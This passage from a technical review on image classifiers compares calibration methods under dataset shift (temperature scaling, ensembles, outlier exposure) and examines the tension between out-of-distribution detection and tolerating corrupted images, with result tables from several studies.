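| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
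| Variational inference | 6.4% | 18.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Dropout, last layer only | 13.6% | 29.2% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 13.5% | 27.5% | 10.6% | 14.8% |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean and mildly corrupted images, but its calibration error rose steeply as the corruption became more severe. It was still better calibrated than the plain network on both image datasets. On CIFAR-10, it removed about 60% of the plain network's ECE at the median and under 40% at the upper quartile.

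Ensembles were the best calibrated and the most accurate under strong corruption. Averaging helps because networks that make the same prediction on clear pictures often make different predictions on damaged ones. If half the networks assign a blurred picture a 90% probability of being a dog and the other half assign it a 90% probability of being a cat, the average for either class can't exceed 50%. By contrast, doubling the number of filters in a single network improved neither accuracy nor calibration at medium and high severities.

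The drawback of ensembles is that ten networks need ten times the memory and computing power of one. Ovadia and colleagues tried ensembles of up to 50 networks and found that five gave most of the benefit.

The Brier scores mostly agree with the ECE. The median on CIFAR-10 was 0.425 for the plain network, 0.392 with temperature scaling, 0.349 with dropout and 0.299 for the ensemble. (The paper's formula divides the score by the number of classes, but the published figures are too large for that.) Dropout on ImageNet is an exception. It cut the median ECE by more than half but had a slightly worse Brier score than the plain network, 0.754 compared with 0.733, presumably because its predictions were less informative.

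The ranking of methods was not the same on every dataset. Variational inference did best on shifted and rotated handwritten digits, but it was hard to get working on larger problems. Ovadia and colleagues also tested a model that predicts clicks on online ads, and simulated shift by randomly replacing some of the ad categories. On this task the ensemble had a better Brier score than the plain model, but its median ECE was no better (10.0% and 9.7%), and temperature scaling made both measures worse.

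### Calibration under natural shifts

Results on artificial corruptions were a weak guide to accuracy under natural shifts, so they might not predict calibration there either. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, using 420 classifiers on eight tasks. Four tasks are medical: breast density in mammograms, disease in chest X-rays, eye damage from diabetes, and tumours in tissue samples. Their shifts include new scanners, hospitals and staining methods. The other four involve wildlife cameras in new places, sketches and clip art in place of photographs, and two image sets with new subgroups of the known classes.

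For each task, the researchers trained six network designs from random weights and fine-tuned four or five pretrained networks, such as DINOv2 and CLIP. They repeated this with five training losses, then applied various calibrators to the trained networks.

The pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both ordinary and shifted pictures. Size doesn't explain the difference, since calibration tended to get worse with size among networks trained from scratch, and a transformer trained from scratch did worse than a DINOv2 transformer of the same size. Pretraining on web pictures may have made the sketches and clip art familiar, though this is a less likely explanation for the medical scans. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that part of the gain in Brier score reflects higher accuracy.

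Without a calibrator, the best training loss combined label smoothing with a penalty on confident predictions. It gave the lowest ECE on shifted images in seven of the eight tasks, and on the two subgroup tasks its ECE was about half that of ordinary training. Once the researchers had fitted a calibrator, no special loss consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy, so an engineer who plans to calibrate a network after training can keep cross-entropy.

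Ensembles again did well, even with only three networks chosen at random from those already trained. Fitting a temperature to each network before averaging worked better on shifted pictures, while averaging first and then fitting one temperature often worked better on ordinary pictures. A likely reason is that averaging calibrated networks makes the ensemble slightly underconfident on ordinary pictures, so accuracy can fall somewhat before the ensemble becomes overconfident. Fitting the temperature last removes this underconfidence.

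### Unrelated textures in the calibration set

The most surprising result came from fitting calibrators with a few outliers. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one photograph of a texture for every ten held-out pictures, labelled the textures as equally likely to belong to each class, and fitted the temperature as usual. For single networks, this gave the best calibration on shifted pictures, whatever the training loss. It worked even for mammograms and chest X-rays, which look nothing like textures.

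They ran this test because a recent calibrator designed for shift used such textures, but its inventors had compared it with methods that didn't. That calibrator computes a separate temperature for each image from the image's energy. When the older calibrators used the same textures, the differences between calibrators were no longer statistically significant. Ordinary temperature scaling with textures gave the most consistent results.

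The textures can't teach temperature scaling to recognise anything, because it has only one adjustable number. They can only raise $T$ and so make the network more cautious about every picture. Suppose a two-class network gives 95% confidence to 100 held-out pictures and is right on 95 of them. It also gives 95% to ten textures, whose labels are half one class and half the other. The best single confidence for all 110 pictures is then

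$$\frac{95 + 10 \times 0.5}{110} = 91\%$$

On ordinary pictures, the network is now underconfident by four percentage points. But if its accuracy on shifted pictures is 85%, its overconfidence on them falls from ten points to six.

This fits the results of Roschewitz and colleagues, who found a trade-off between calibration on ordinary and shifted images on five of the eight tasks. Calibrators fitted with textures sometimes had a much higher ECE on ordinary images. The same effect may also explain why textures often made ensembles' calibration worse on both kinds of image. Averaging already lowers an ensemble's confidence, so lowering it further could easily make the ensemble underconfident. Raising $T$ by a fixed amount, without textures, might work just as well for single networks and would be an easy comparison to run.

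### Results from 2026

Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image networks on four collections of satellite and aerial images, training only a final linear layer for each network. On clean images, the expected calibration error (ECE) averaged about 4%. Under the third of five levels of simulated cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and all but one network had an ECE above 20%. At the fifth level, accuracy was 15% and the ECE ranged from 32% to 82%. Nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence.

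The heaviest cloud covers the whole image, but the calibration test is still fair because a network should have low confidence when it has little information.

Temperature scaling did not reduce calibration error here. At the third level of cloud, the average ECE went from 40.0% to 40.3% for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 24.1% to 25.1% for general-purpose networks. It did better in Ovadia and colleagues' tests, probably because their plain networks were overconfident, so fitting $T$ on clean images lowered confidence everywhere. The linear layers in the satellite study were already well calibrated on clean images, which left little to correct.

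Ensembles helped only partly, but this was a weak test of them. Each ensemble consisted of five linear layers on top of the same unchanged network, so its members' predictions could differ much less than those of separately trained networks. Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the linear layer with a Gaussian process, which models a range of functions consistent with the training data. As with the textures, calibration improved under shift but worsened on ordinary images. The ECE roughly halved under heavy cloud but rose from 3.6% to 10.8% on clean images.

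Choosing the network with the best calibration on clean images was hardly better than choosing at random. The rank correlation between expected calibration error (ECE) on clean images and ECE under the third level of cloud was 0.07, compared with 0.39 for accuracy. Passing uncertain images to a person didn't help much either. As severity rose, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions stopped improving accuracy on the rest, because many mistakes were confident.

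The networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images had a higher average expected calibration error (ECE) than the general-purpose ones for every type and severity of corruption. Their features also changed less when the images were corrupted. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that these stable features give the final layer little information about the corruption, so its confidence stays high. They present this only as a hypothesis, since the two groups of networks also differ in design and size, and one satellite network with equally stable features was the least overconfident of all.

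Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, adapted CLIP to new tasks by tuning only the text that accompanies each class name, with 16 pictures per class. CLIP became underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on other classes, which it can still recognise from their names. No single temperature can correct both, because the first group needs a $T$ below 1 and the second a $T$ above 1. Their method adds two terms to the training loss. One keeps the correct class's lead over the others large and steady from picture to picture, and the other keeps the class descriptions close to their original arrangement. Together, the two terms lowered the ECE on both groups.

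Overconfidence can also build up late in ordinary training. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and found the lowest ECE around epoch 60. After that, accuracy rose only a little while the ECE climbed to 3.4%. They saw the same pattern in a vision transformer and a language model. They propose saving the early network and penalising later versions for departing from its predictions.

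The 3.4% ECE is for ordinary test pictures, and a low ECE on those is weak evidence of good calibration on shifted ones. Ovadia and colleagues and Lehmann and colleagues both found that good calibration on clean data usually doesn't carry over to shifted data. The early network may be an exception if it stays unsure about the pictures it is likely to get wrong, but only tests on shifted pictures can show that.

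### Confidence when no class is correct

Calibration measures how closely a classifier's confidence matches its share of correct answers. Every answer for an outlier is wrong, so the right confidence for a photograph of a house number would be zero. But a CIFAR-10 classifier's top probability can't fall below 10%, because the probabilities are spread over ten classes.

One response is to drop the idea of calibration for outliers and only check that the network is less sure about them. Ovadia and colleagues do this by plotting the confidence and the entropy of the predictions. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread:

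$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

The entropy of a prediction is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln k$, when all $k$ classes are equally likely. Temperature scaling produced the highest entropy when the CIFAR-10 networks were given pictures of house numbers, but it was far from the best method on corrupted pictures. A method that gives high entropy on outliers is therefore not necessarily well calibrated under shift.

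The other response is to count every outlier as a mistake. Confidence then has to match the chance that the input belongs to a known class and the network names that class correctly. Ovadia and colleagues used this approach with DNA sequences from ten known and 60 unknown types of bacteria. Even for the best method, the ensemble, fewer than 65% of the predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct.

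Under this definition, the right confidence depends on how common outliers are. Suppose a network gives 90% confidence to a set of ordinary pictures and is right on 90% of them. If it gives the same confidence to an equal number of outliers, only 45% of its answers at that level are right. With one outlier per 100 ordinary pictures, 89% are right. A network calibrated for the first mixture would be badly underconfident on the second.

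Hendrycks and colleagues tested outlier exposure in this way in 2018, with equal numbers of ordinary pictures and outliers. They fitted separate temperatures to the original and fine-tuned networks, using held-out ordinary pictures. The table gives the RMS calibration error.

| Known classes | Temperature scaling | With outlier exposure | With outlier exposure and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 22.3% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
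| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

Outlier exposure cut the error by more than half on CIFAR-10 and by 40% or more in the other three cases. The last column removes the lower limit on confidence by stretching the top probability $p$ to run from 0 to 1:

$$p' = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

For CIFAR-10, rescaling confidence so that its lowest possible value is 0% changes 10% to 0% and 84% to 82%. Without rescaling, a network that responds perfectly to outliers, by giving every class the same probability, is still ten points overconfident on them. With 100 or 200 classes, the lowest possible confidence is already 1% or less, so rescaling makes almost no difference.

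Hendrycks and colleagues also worried that calibration error can hide a classifier's failure to identify its mistakes. A classifier that is right 99 times out of 100 and always has 99% confidence has an ECE of 0, although its confidence can't be used to find the wrong answer. They added the soft F1 score, which is high only when low confidence falls mainly on the mistakes. The classifier in this example would score 1%. On the CIFAR-10 mixture, outlier exposure raised the score from 39.9% to 69.7%.

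These results show that outlier exposure makes confidence more accurate when half of all inputs are outliers. They don't show that it improves calibration on shifted pictures of known classes, because all the known-class pictures in the test came from the original source. The only unfamiliar pictures were outliers, which all counted as mistakes, so lower confidence on anything unfamiliar could only help. On blurred pictures of a known class, such as dogs, lower confidence helps only to the extent that accuracy also drops. If the network labels 80% of blurred dog pictures correctly but with 30% confidence, its ECE on them is 50%, and the test on the mixture wouldn't reveal this error.

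The texture experiment is the closest evidence that outlier exposure can improve calibration on shifted known classes. It is indirect, because the textures changed only the temperature, while outlier exposure changes every weight and can lower confidence much more on some pictures than on others. A direct test would measure the same network's ECE and Brier score on CIFAR-10-C at each severity, before and after outlier exposure. It should also include an ensemble of five ordinary networks for comparison, since ensembles improve calibration under shift without outliers.

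## When detecting outliers conflicts with tolerating change

The easiest way to catch more outliers is to flag anything unusual, but that also flags blurred pictures of dogs. The usual outlier detection test has no such pictures, so it doesn't penalise this, and the usual dataset shift test doesn't penalise a classifier for calling a house number a dog because it contains no house numbers. A network can therefore improve on one test while getting worse on the other, and researchers will notice only if they run both tests on the same network or combine their pictures in a single test.

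### Full-spectrum detection

Zhang and colleagues included a mixed test, called full-spectrum detection, in OpenOOD v1.5. The outliers are the same as in the standard test, but the detector should also accept shifted pictures of known classes. For ImageNet, these are all of ImageNet-R, all of ImageNet-V2, and 10,000 pictures from ImageNet-C, spread evenly over its 75 combinations of corruption and severity. The test therefore has about 50,000 shifted pictures and 45,000 ordinary ones that the detector should accept. The table gives the AUROC for a ResNet-50.

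| Training and score | Near, standard | Near, full spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | 76.02% | 60.79% | 85.23% | 72.32% |
| Ordinary training, GradNorm | 72.96% | 62.70% | 90.25% | 83.49% |
| Ordinary training, SHE | 73.78% | 61.21% | 90.92% | 83.04% |
| AugMix, MSP | 77.49% | 63.14% | 86.67% | 74.62% |

GradNorm computes its score from the gradients a picture produces, and SHE compares a picture's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class. Most detectors in the benchmark lost more than 10 points on near outliers.

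AUROC is an average over pairs of pictures, so the full-spectrum AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROCs for ordinary and shifted pictures. For MSP and near outliers, the AUROC is 76.0% on ordinary pictures and 60.8% on the mixture, so it must be about 47% on shifted pictures alone. Because this is below 50%, the network was more confident about the unknown object than about the known one that looked different in slightly more than half of the pairs.

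Many of the answers discarded by such flags were wrong, which weakens Zhang and colleagues' objection that the flags throw away usable answers. The network's accuracy was 76.2% on ordinary pictures and 54.4% on the mixture, which implies only about 35% on the shifted pictures. The full-spectrum test counts every flag on a shifted picture as an error, even though the network would have labelled roughly two thirds of those pictures wrongly. The drop in AUROC therefore partly reflects the network's low accuracy on shifted pictures.

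Training with AugMix raised the near AUROC of SHE from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best result in this test, but left its far AUROC unchanged. MOS, which sorts the classes into broad groups and then chooses within a group, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. DINOv2 still outperformed a network of the same design trained only on ImageNet.

### ImageNet-OOD

Researchers can also try to remove changes in appearance from the outliers instead of adding them to the known classes. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built a set of outliers that resemble ImageNet's pictures in everything but class. They started from a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K because its pictures were collected in the same way as the standard ImageNet's.

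They removed the thousand known classes, along with any broader or narrower terms. This excluded "frozen dessert", for example, because it includes ice cream. They also removed all living things, because WordNet classifies them inconsistently. Its "herbivore" class contains pictures of cattle, a known class, but WordNet doesn't link the two.

A less obvious problem arises when a classifier has learned a broader distinction than its labels suggest. A network trained only on the classes "dog" and "vehicle", for example, may have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat is then a new class according to the labels, but it still fits the animal category the network has learned. To avoid such cases, Yang and colleagues used WordNet to widen each ImageNet class as far as possible without overlapping another, and dropped candidate outlier classes that fell inside the widened classes.

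They then spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes that people can tell apart from ImageNet's by eye. This ruled out violas, which look like violins. A final six-hour review removed mislabelled pictures and left 31,807. If one person did the review, they spent less than 0.7 seconds on each picture, so some pictures probably still have objects from ImageNet's classes in the background.

The next table gives average AUROC over 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The outliers come from OpenImage-O in the first results column and from ImageNet-OOD in the others. The last three columns replace ordinary pictures with shifted pictures of known classes.

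| Score | Ordinary, OpenImage-O | Ordinary, ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Largest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 52.3% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 51.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

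ASH scored 5.5 points higher than MSP on OpenImage-O but 0.3 points lower on ImageNet-OOD. Among the other eight detectors, the largest improvement over MSP was 0.9 points. On the three shifted sets, MSP did better than all of them but was still close to chance.

The newer detectors may do better on OpenImage-O because its pictures look different, or because their content is further from ImageNet's. To separate these explanations, Yang and colleagues divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by the pictures' distance from their nearest ImageNet neighbour, measured in the features of a network trained on an unrelated collection. At the same distance, energy, ViM and ReAct (which caps unusually large activations) all flagged ImageNet-R pictures more readily than the new objects in ImageNet-OOD, so they seem to respond more to style than to class.

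In one example, the network still classified a zoomed-in photograph of an ostrich as an ostrich with 98% confidence, and MSP still ranked it as more normal than 95% of ImageNet-OOD. With ViM and ReAct, zooming in lowered that figure from over 99% to about 61%.

Another test ran the detectors on networks with random weights, which have learned no classes, so their scores should be no better than chance at identifying outliers. This was true on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors still flagged strongly blurred pictures as outliers and accepted noisy ones as normal. The scores can therefore respond to simple image statistics, but this test doesn't measure how much trained networks rely on them.

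The finding that newer detectors hardly help may not extend to other networks. The Mahalanobis distance reached only 64.8% on ImageNet-OOD, but it was the best detector on NINCO when combined with the right vision transformer. ImageNet-OOD also excludes all living things, so it can't test for errors such as mistaking Galápagos fur seals for sea lions.

### The question a classifier answers

Li and colleagues object to confidence scores because the scores measure doubt about which known class a picture belongs to. They object similarly to scores based on features, because a large distance from the usual features shows that a picture produces an unusual internal pattern, not that it belongs to a new class.

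Li and colleagues built an "oracle" detector, with information that no real detector would have, to find out how much of the problem lies in the features. It is a linear classifier trained on the features of labelled ordinary pictures and labelled outliers, then tested on other pictures from the same two sources. They call its error, 100% minus the AUROC, irreducible. With ImageNet-OOD as the outliers, this error was still above 5% for the largest DINOv2 network.

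They also tried to improve the Mahalanobis detector by reducing the features to the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions in which ordinary pictures and outliers together varied most, and keeping the number that gave the best AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average over four networks. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect textures and plants, so a user who doesn't know what outliers to expect couldn't choose the right ones.

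Calling the oracle's error "irreducible" is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find, and earlier layers may contain information that the last layer lacks. But the oracle may also do too well, because it can learn to recognise the source of the outliers, as Lee and Kang's linear fits did. It is best understood as an estimate of how much a detector could gain from seeing the outliers in advance.

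Li and colleagues have a similar objection to ensembles and other methods that measure uncertainty about a network's weights. With unlimited training data from the known classes, this uncertainty would disappear, but outliers would still exist. They tested this by training a final layer on top of fixed features to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, outlier detection got worse.

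The two kinds of test are easy to confuse, as one of Li and colleagues' language examples also shows. They used BART, a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and treated sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, as outliers. When the threshold accepted 95% of ordinary pairs, MSP accepted 96% of the SNLI pairs, which they count as a failure. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so this is covariate shift, and a tolerant classifier should accept the pairs if it labels them correctly.

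What counts as an outlier also depends on the user. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each breed of dog is on average 100 times rarer than each breed of cat. A model of how common each breed is would therefore give every dog a higher outlier score than any cat, which wouldn't help someone looking for other kinds of animal.

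### Outlier exposure and shifted pictures

Outlier exposure gives a network some of the information that ordinary training lacks, but Li and colleagues found that it can also make the network much less tolerant of change. They trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, three times each, using TIN-597 as the auxiliary outliers. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and on two other photo datasets with the same classes, CINIC-10 and STL-10 (excluding its monkey class, which CIFAR-10 lacks). Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on the shifted sets by over 10%.

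The CIFAR-10 studies discussed earlier found that accuracy fell by just 0.1 to 1.3 points, but they measured it only on ordinary pictures. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy on both ordinary and shifted pictures, using Gaussian noise added to the ordinary test pictures as the shift. The rows with auxiliary outliers use the outlier exposure loss, and the AUROC is an average over several sets of test outliers.

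| Known classes | Auxiliary outliers | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with noise | Outlier AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 96.11% | 87.35% | 89.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-RC | 96.04% | 72.57% | 98.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 95.94% | 80.51% | 97.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 80.99% | 55.95% | 80.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | 80.21% | 45.48% | 95.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 80.15% | 46.25% | 93.50% |
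| ImageNet-200 | None | 85.15% | 74.84% | 86.98% |
| ImageNet-200 | 800 other ImageNet classes | 84.92% | 74.75% | 89.05% |

On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure with ImageNet-RC, a shrunken version of ImageNet, lowered accuracy by 0.07 points on ordinary pictures and 14.8 points on noisy ones. The studies therefore seem to disagree mostly because they used different test pictures. A network can keep its accuracy on familiar pictures, which training rewards directly, while losing it on slightly different ones.

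Lower confidence alone doesn't reduce accuracy, because the highest-scoring class can stay the same. But outlier exposure trains the network to give all classes nearly equal logits when an image is unfamiliar. If the network does the same for a noisy image of a dog, a small disturbance is probably enough to change which class scores highest.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the loss on shifted pictures. In this report's notation, it is

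$$\text{shifted loss} \;\ge\; C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[H(\mathcal{U}; f(x')) - \ln k\right]^{1/2} - 2d$$

Here $x'$ is a test outlier, $C$ is a constant, and $d$ measures how differently networks of this type can treat shifted pictures and outliers. The middle term reaches zero when the network gives every class the same probability for every outlier. Better detection in this sense therefore raises the lower bound on the shifted loss, unless $d$ is large.

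However, the inequality limits the cross-entropy loss, not the accuracy. A network that gives a noisy picture of a dog a 30% probability of being a dog, and less than 8% for each other class, has a fairly high loss but still classifies the picture correctly. The inequality explains why confidence should fall on shifted pictures, but the evidence that accuracy falls comes from the experiments.

### Differences in the auxiliary outliers

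How much accuracy the network loses may depend on which pictures it learns to treat as outliers. ImageNet contains many dogs, ships and trucks, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. Unless ImageNet-RC leaves them out, a CIFAR-10 network trained with it learns to be unsure about known classes that look slightly different, when it should tolerate the change. TIN-597 leaves out classes related to CIFAR's, and it reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy on noisy pictures by less than half as much as ImageNet-RC did. On CIFAR-100 the two sets reduced accuracy by almost the same amount, so overlap can't be the whole explanation.

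Li and colleagues' result has another possible cause. The photographs in STL-10 and TIN-597 come from ImageNet, as do many in CINIC-10. Their network may have learned to treat the look of a shrunken ImageNet photograph as a sign of an outlier, and so done badly on ImageNet's dogs and ships. Repeating the experiment with auxiliary outliers from another source would test this. This explanation wouldn't account for the loss on CIFAR-10-C, whose pictures come from CIFAR-10 itself.

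On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure barely reduced accuracy on noisy pictures, though the noise was strong enough to lower the original network's accuracy by 10 points. Outlier exposure also raised the AUROC by only 2 points. The simplest explanation is that it changed this network's behaviour very little.

Li and colleagues also report a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, while Zhang and colleagues found a loss of only 0.4 points in OpenOOD v1.5. Both teams used the same type of network and the same auxiliary outliers, and Li and colleagues adapted the OpenOOD code, so the published settings don't explain the difference.

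Known classes among the training outliers can badly harm WOODS, a related method. WOODS trains a detector on unlabelled pictures collected while the classifier is in use, and pushes as many of them as possible to the outlier side. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a collection also contains shifted pictures of known classes. In the paper's experiments, WOODS was only 52.8% accurate on a shifted version of CIFAR-10.

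Their own method, SCONE, reached 84.7%. It requires ordinary pictures to have an energy well below the detection threshold. A shifted picture of a dog has features close to those of an ordinary one, so lowering the ordinary picture's energy tends to lower the shifted picture's too. But when Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained both SCONE and WOODS with ImageNet-RC, SCONE did no better than WOODS on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures (78.8% against 80.1%).

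### Reducing the conflict

Zhang, Feng and colleagues varied the weight on the outlier loss in separate runs on CIFAR-10. A weight of 0.0005 achieved about nine tenths of the reduction in missed outliers that the usual 0.5 did, and added less than half as many errors on noisy pictures.

Fine-tuning with energy margins also lowered accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures, to 79.0%, even though it doesn't explicitly require equal probabilities. Zhang, Feng and colleagues explain that its gradient is strongest on the largest logit, so the probabilities still tend to even out.

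One proposal is to separate the outlier score from the prediction. The network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which describes a range of possible class probabilities instead of a single set. With two classes, the parameters (9, 1) and (90, 10) both give an average prediction of 90% and 10%, but the first distribution is much more spread out. Fine-tuning increases the spread for auxiliary outliers and penalises any change in the average prediction. If the network classified a teapot as a cat before fine-tuning, it still does so afterwards, but the wide spread marks the teapot as an outlier.

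On CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC, this method had an AUROC of 98.5% and an accuracy of 88.0% on noisy pictures, slightly above the original network's. So some of the conflict between detection and tolerance is avoidable, at least for Gaussian noise. Adding the penalty on changed predictions to ordinary outlier exposure restored accuracy on noisy pictures to 87.4%, but raised the share of missed outliers from 6.6% to 29.6%. This is good evidence that the conflict comes from requiring equal probabilities.

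### How far the criticism goes

Li and colleagues advise researchers to choose deliberately between detecting shifted pictures and handling them well. Their case against training with outliers is weaker, because auxiliary outliers can be useful without anyone defining "everything else", and outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of outliers in their own tests. The theoretical case that Yao and colleagues make for varied outliers also supports training with them.

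Li and colleagues also tried an extra class for outliers. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and filled the extra class with cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The experiment shows that the choice of outliers matters, but two classes are far fewer than anyone would use in practice.

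Larger pretraining also helps a lot, but detection remains far from reliable. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary pictures, MSP accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD's outliers with a ResNet-50 and 56% with the largest DINOv2 network. When the largest logit was used instead, the figures were 80% and 45%. Li and colleagues also found a jump in AUROC for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which contains the classes in ImageNet-OOD. Some of the benefit of pretraining may therefore come from training on the outliers' classes.

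A detector is sometimes right to flag a changed picture of a known class. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that detectors should flag changes in appearance that make the task impossible, such as fog that completely hides a dog. It describes a continuum from harmless corruption to damage that makes a prediction meaningless, with no agreed boundary. Wang and colleagues would prefer classifiers that stay accurate despite the change, but because accuracy does fall in practice, they also want detectors to flag it.

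### Judging a system by the answers it accepts

Failure detection does not require a boundary between outliers and changes the classifier should tolerate. A system should accept a picture if the classifier labels it correctly and flag it if the classifier is wrong for any reason. Every outlier counts as a mistake. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* recommends this standard for systems that monitor a network in use, because they are meant to discard wrong predictions.

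Testers can summarise the result with a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted inputs that it gets wrong:

$$\text{coverage}(\lambda) = P(S < \lambda), \qquad \text{risk}(\lambda) = P(\text{wrong} \mid S < \lambda)$$

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier receives ten pictures. The table lists them from most to least confident. Each row gives the coverage and risk if the system accepts that picture and all those above it.

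| Picture | Label given | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | Truck | 10% | 0% |
| Ship | Ship | 20% | 0% |
| Pickup (outlier) | Truck | 30% | 33% |
| Horse | Horse | 40% | 25% |
| Frog | Frog | 50% | 20% |
| Blurred dog | Dog | 60% | 17% |
| Bird | Bird | 70% | 14% |
| Deer | Horse | 80% | 25% |
| House number (outlier) | Ship | 90% | 33% |
| Blurred cat | Dog | 100% | 40% |

The average of the ten risks, which approximates the area under the curve, is 21%. A perfect ranking, with all six correct answers first, would have an average of 11%.

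This ranking detects outliers poorly, with an AUROC of 56%, because the network assigns such high confidence to the pickup. Yet the ranking separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 83%. A perfect outlier detector that ranked the other eight pictures at random would average only 75%, because it wouldn't separate the misclassified deer and the blurred cat from the correct answers. At 70% coverage, the detector's risk would average 25%, compared with 14% for the classifier's confidence.

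Yang and colleagues found a similar reversal in practice. On a mixture of ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD, the largest logit was better than MSP at detecting new classes, 80.5% to 79.8%, but MSP was better at detecting failures, 86.9% to 84.1%. The two scores ranked the outliers almost identically, and the largest logit's small lead came from ranking misclassified ImageNet pictures as more normal. That helps when the goal is to accept all known classes but hurts when the goal is to catch mistakes. MSP was the best failure detector in all five of their comparisons, three of which included shifted pictures.

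Failure detection isn't the right standard for every purpose. Someone collecting pictures of new classes to retrain a network needs to separate pickups, a new class, from misclassified deer, but failure detection treats both as failures. The results also depend on the mix of inputs and on the classifier's accuracy. The AUROC for failures can mislead when used to compare different classifiers, because a weak classifier may make many mistakes that are easy to detect. Risk at a fixed coverage is a fairer comparison because it includes those mistakes.

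This standard also gives a rough idea of when outlier exposure is worth using. In Zhang, Feng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with ImageNet-RC as the auxiliary outliers, the original network accepted 42.0% of the test outliers and the network with outlier exposure accepted 6.6%. If both networks accept every picture of a known class and those pictures are ordinary, outlier exposure lowers the risk once outliers make up about 0.2% of the inputs. If those pictures are all noisy, the threshold rises to about 37%, or about 22% with TIN-597 as the auxiliary outliers. A real system would also flag some of the noisy pictures, so measured risk-coverage curves for both networks would give a better answer.
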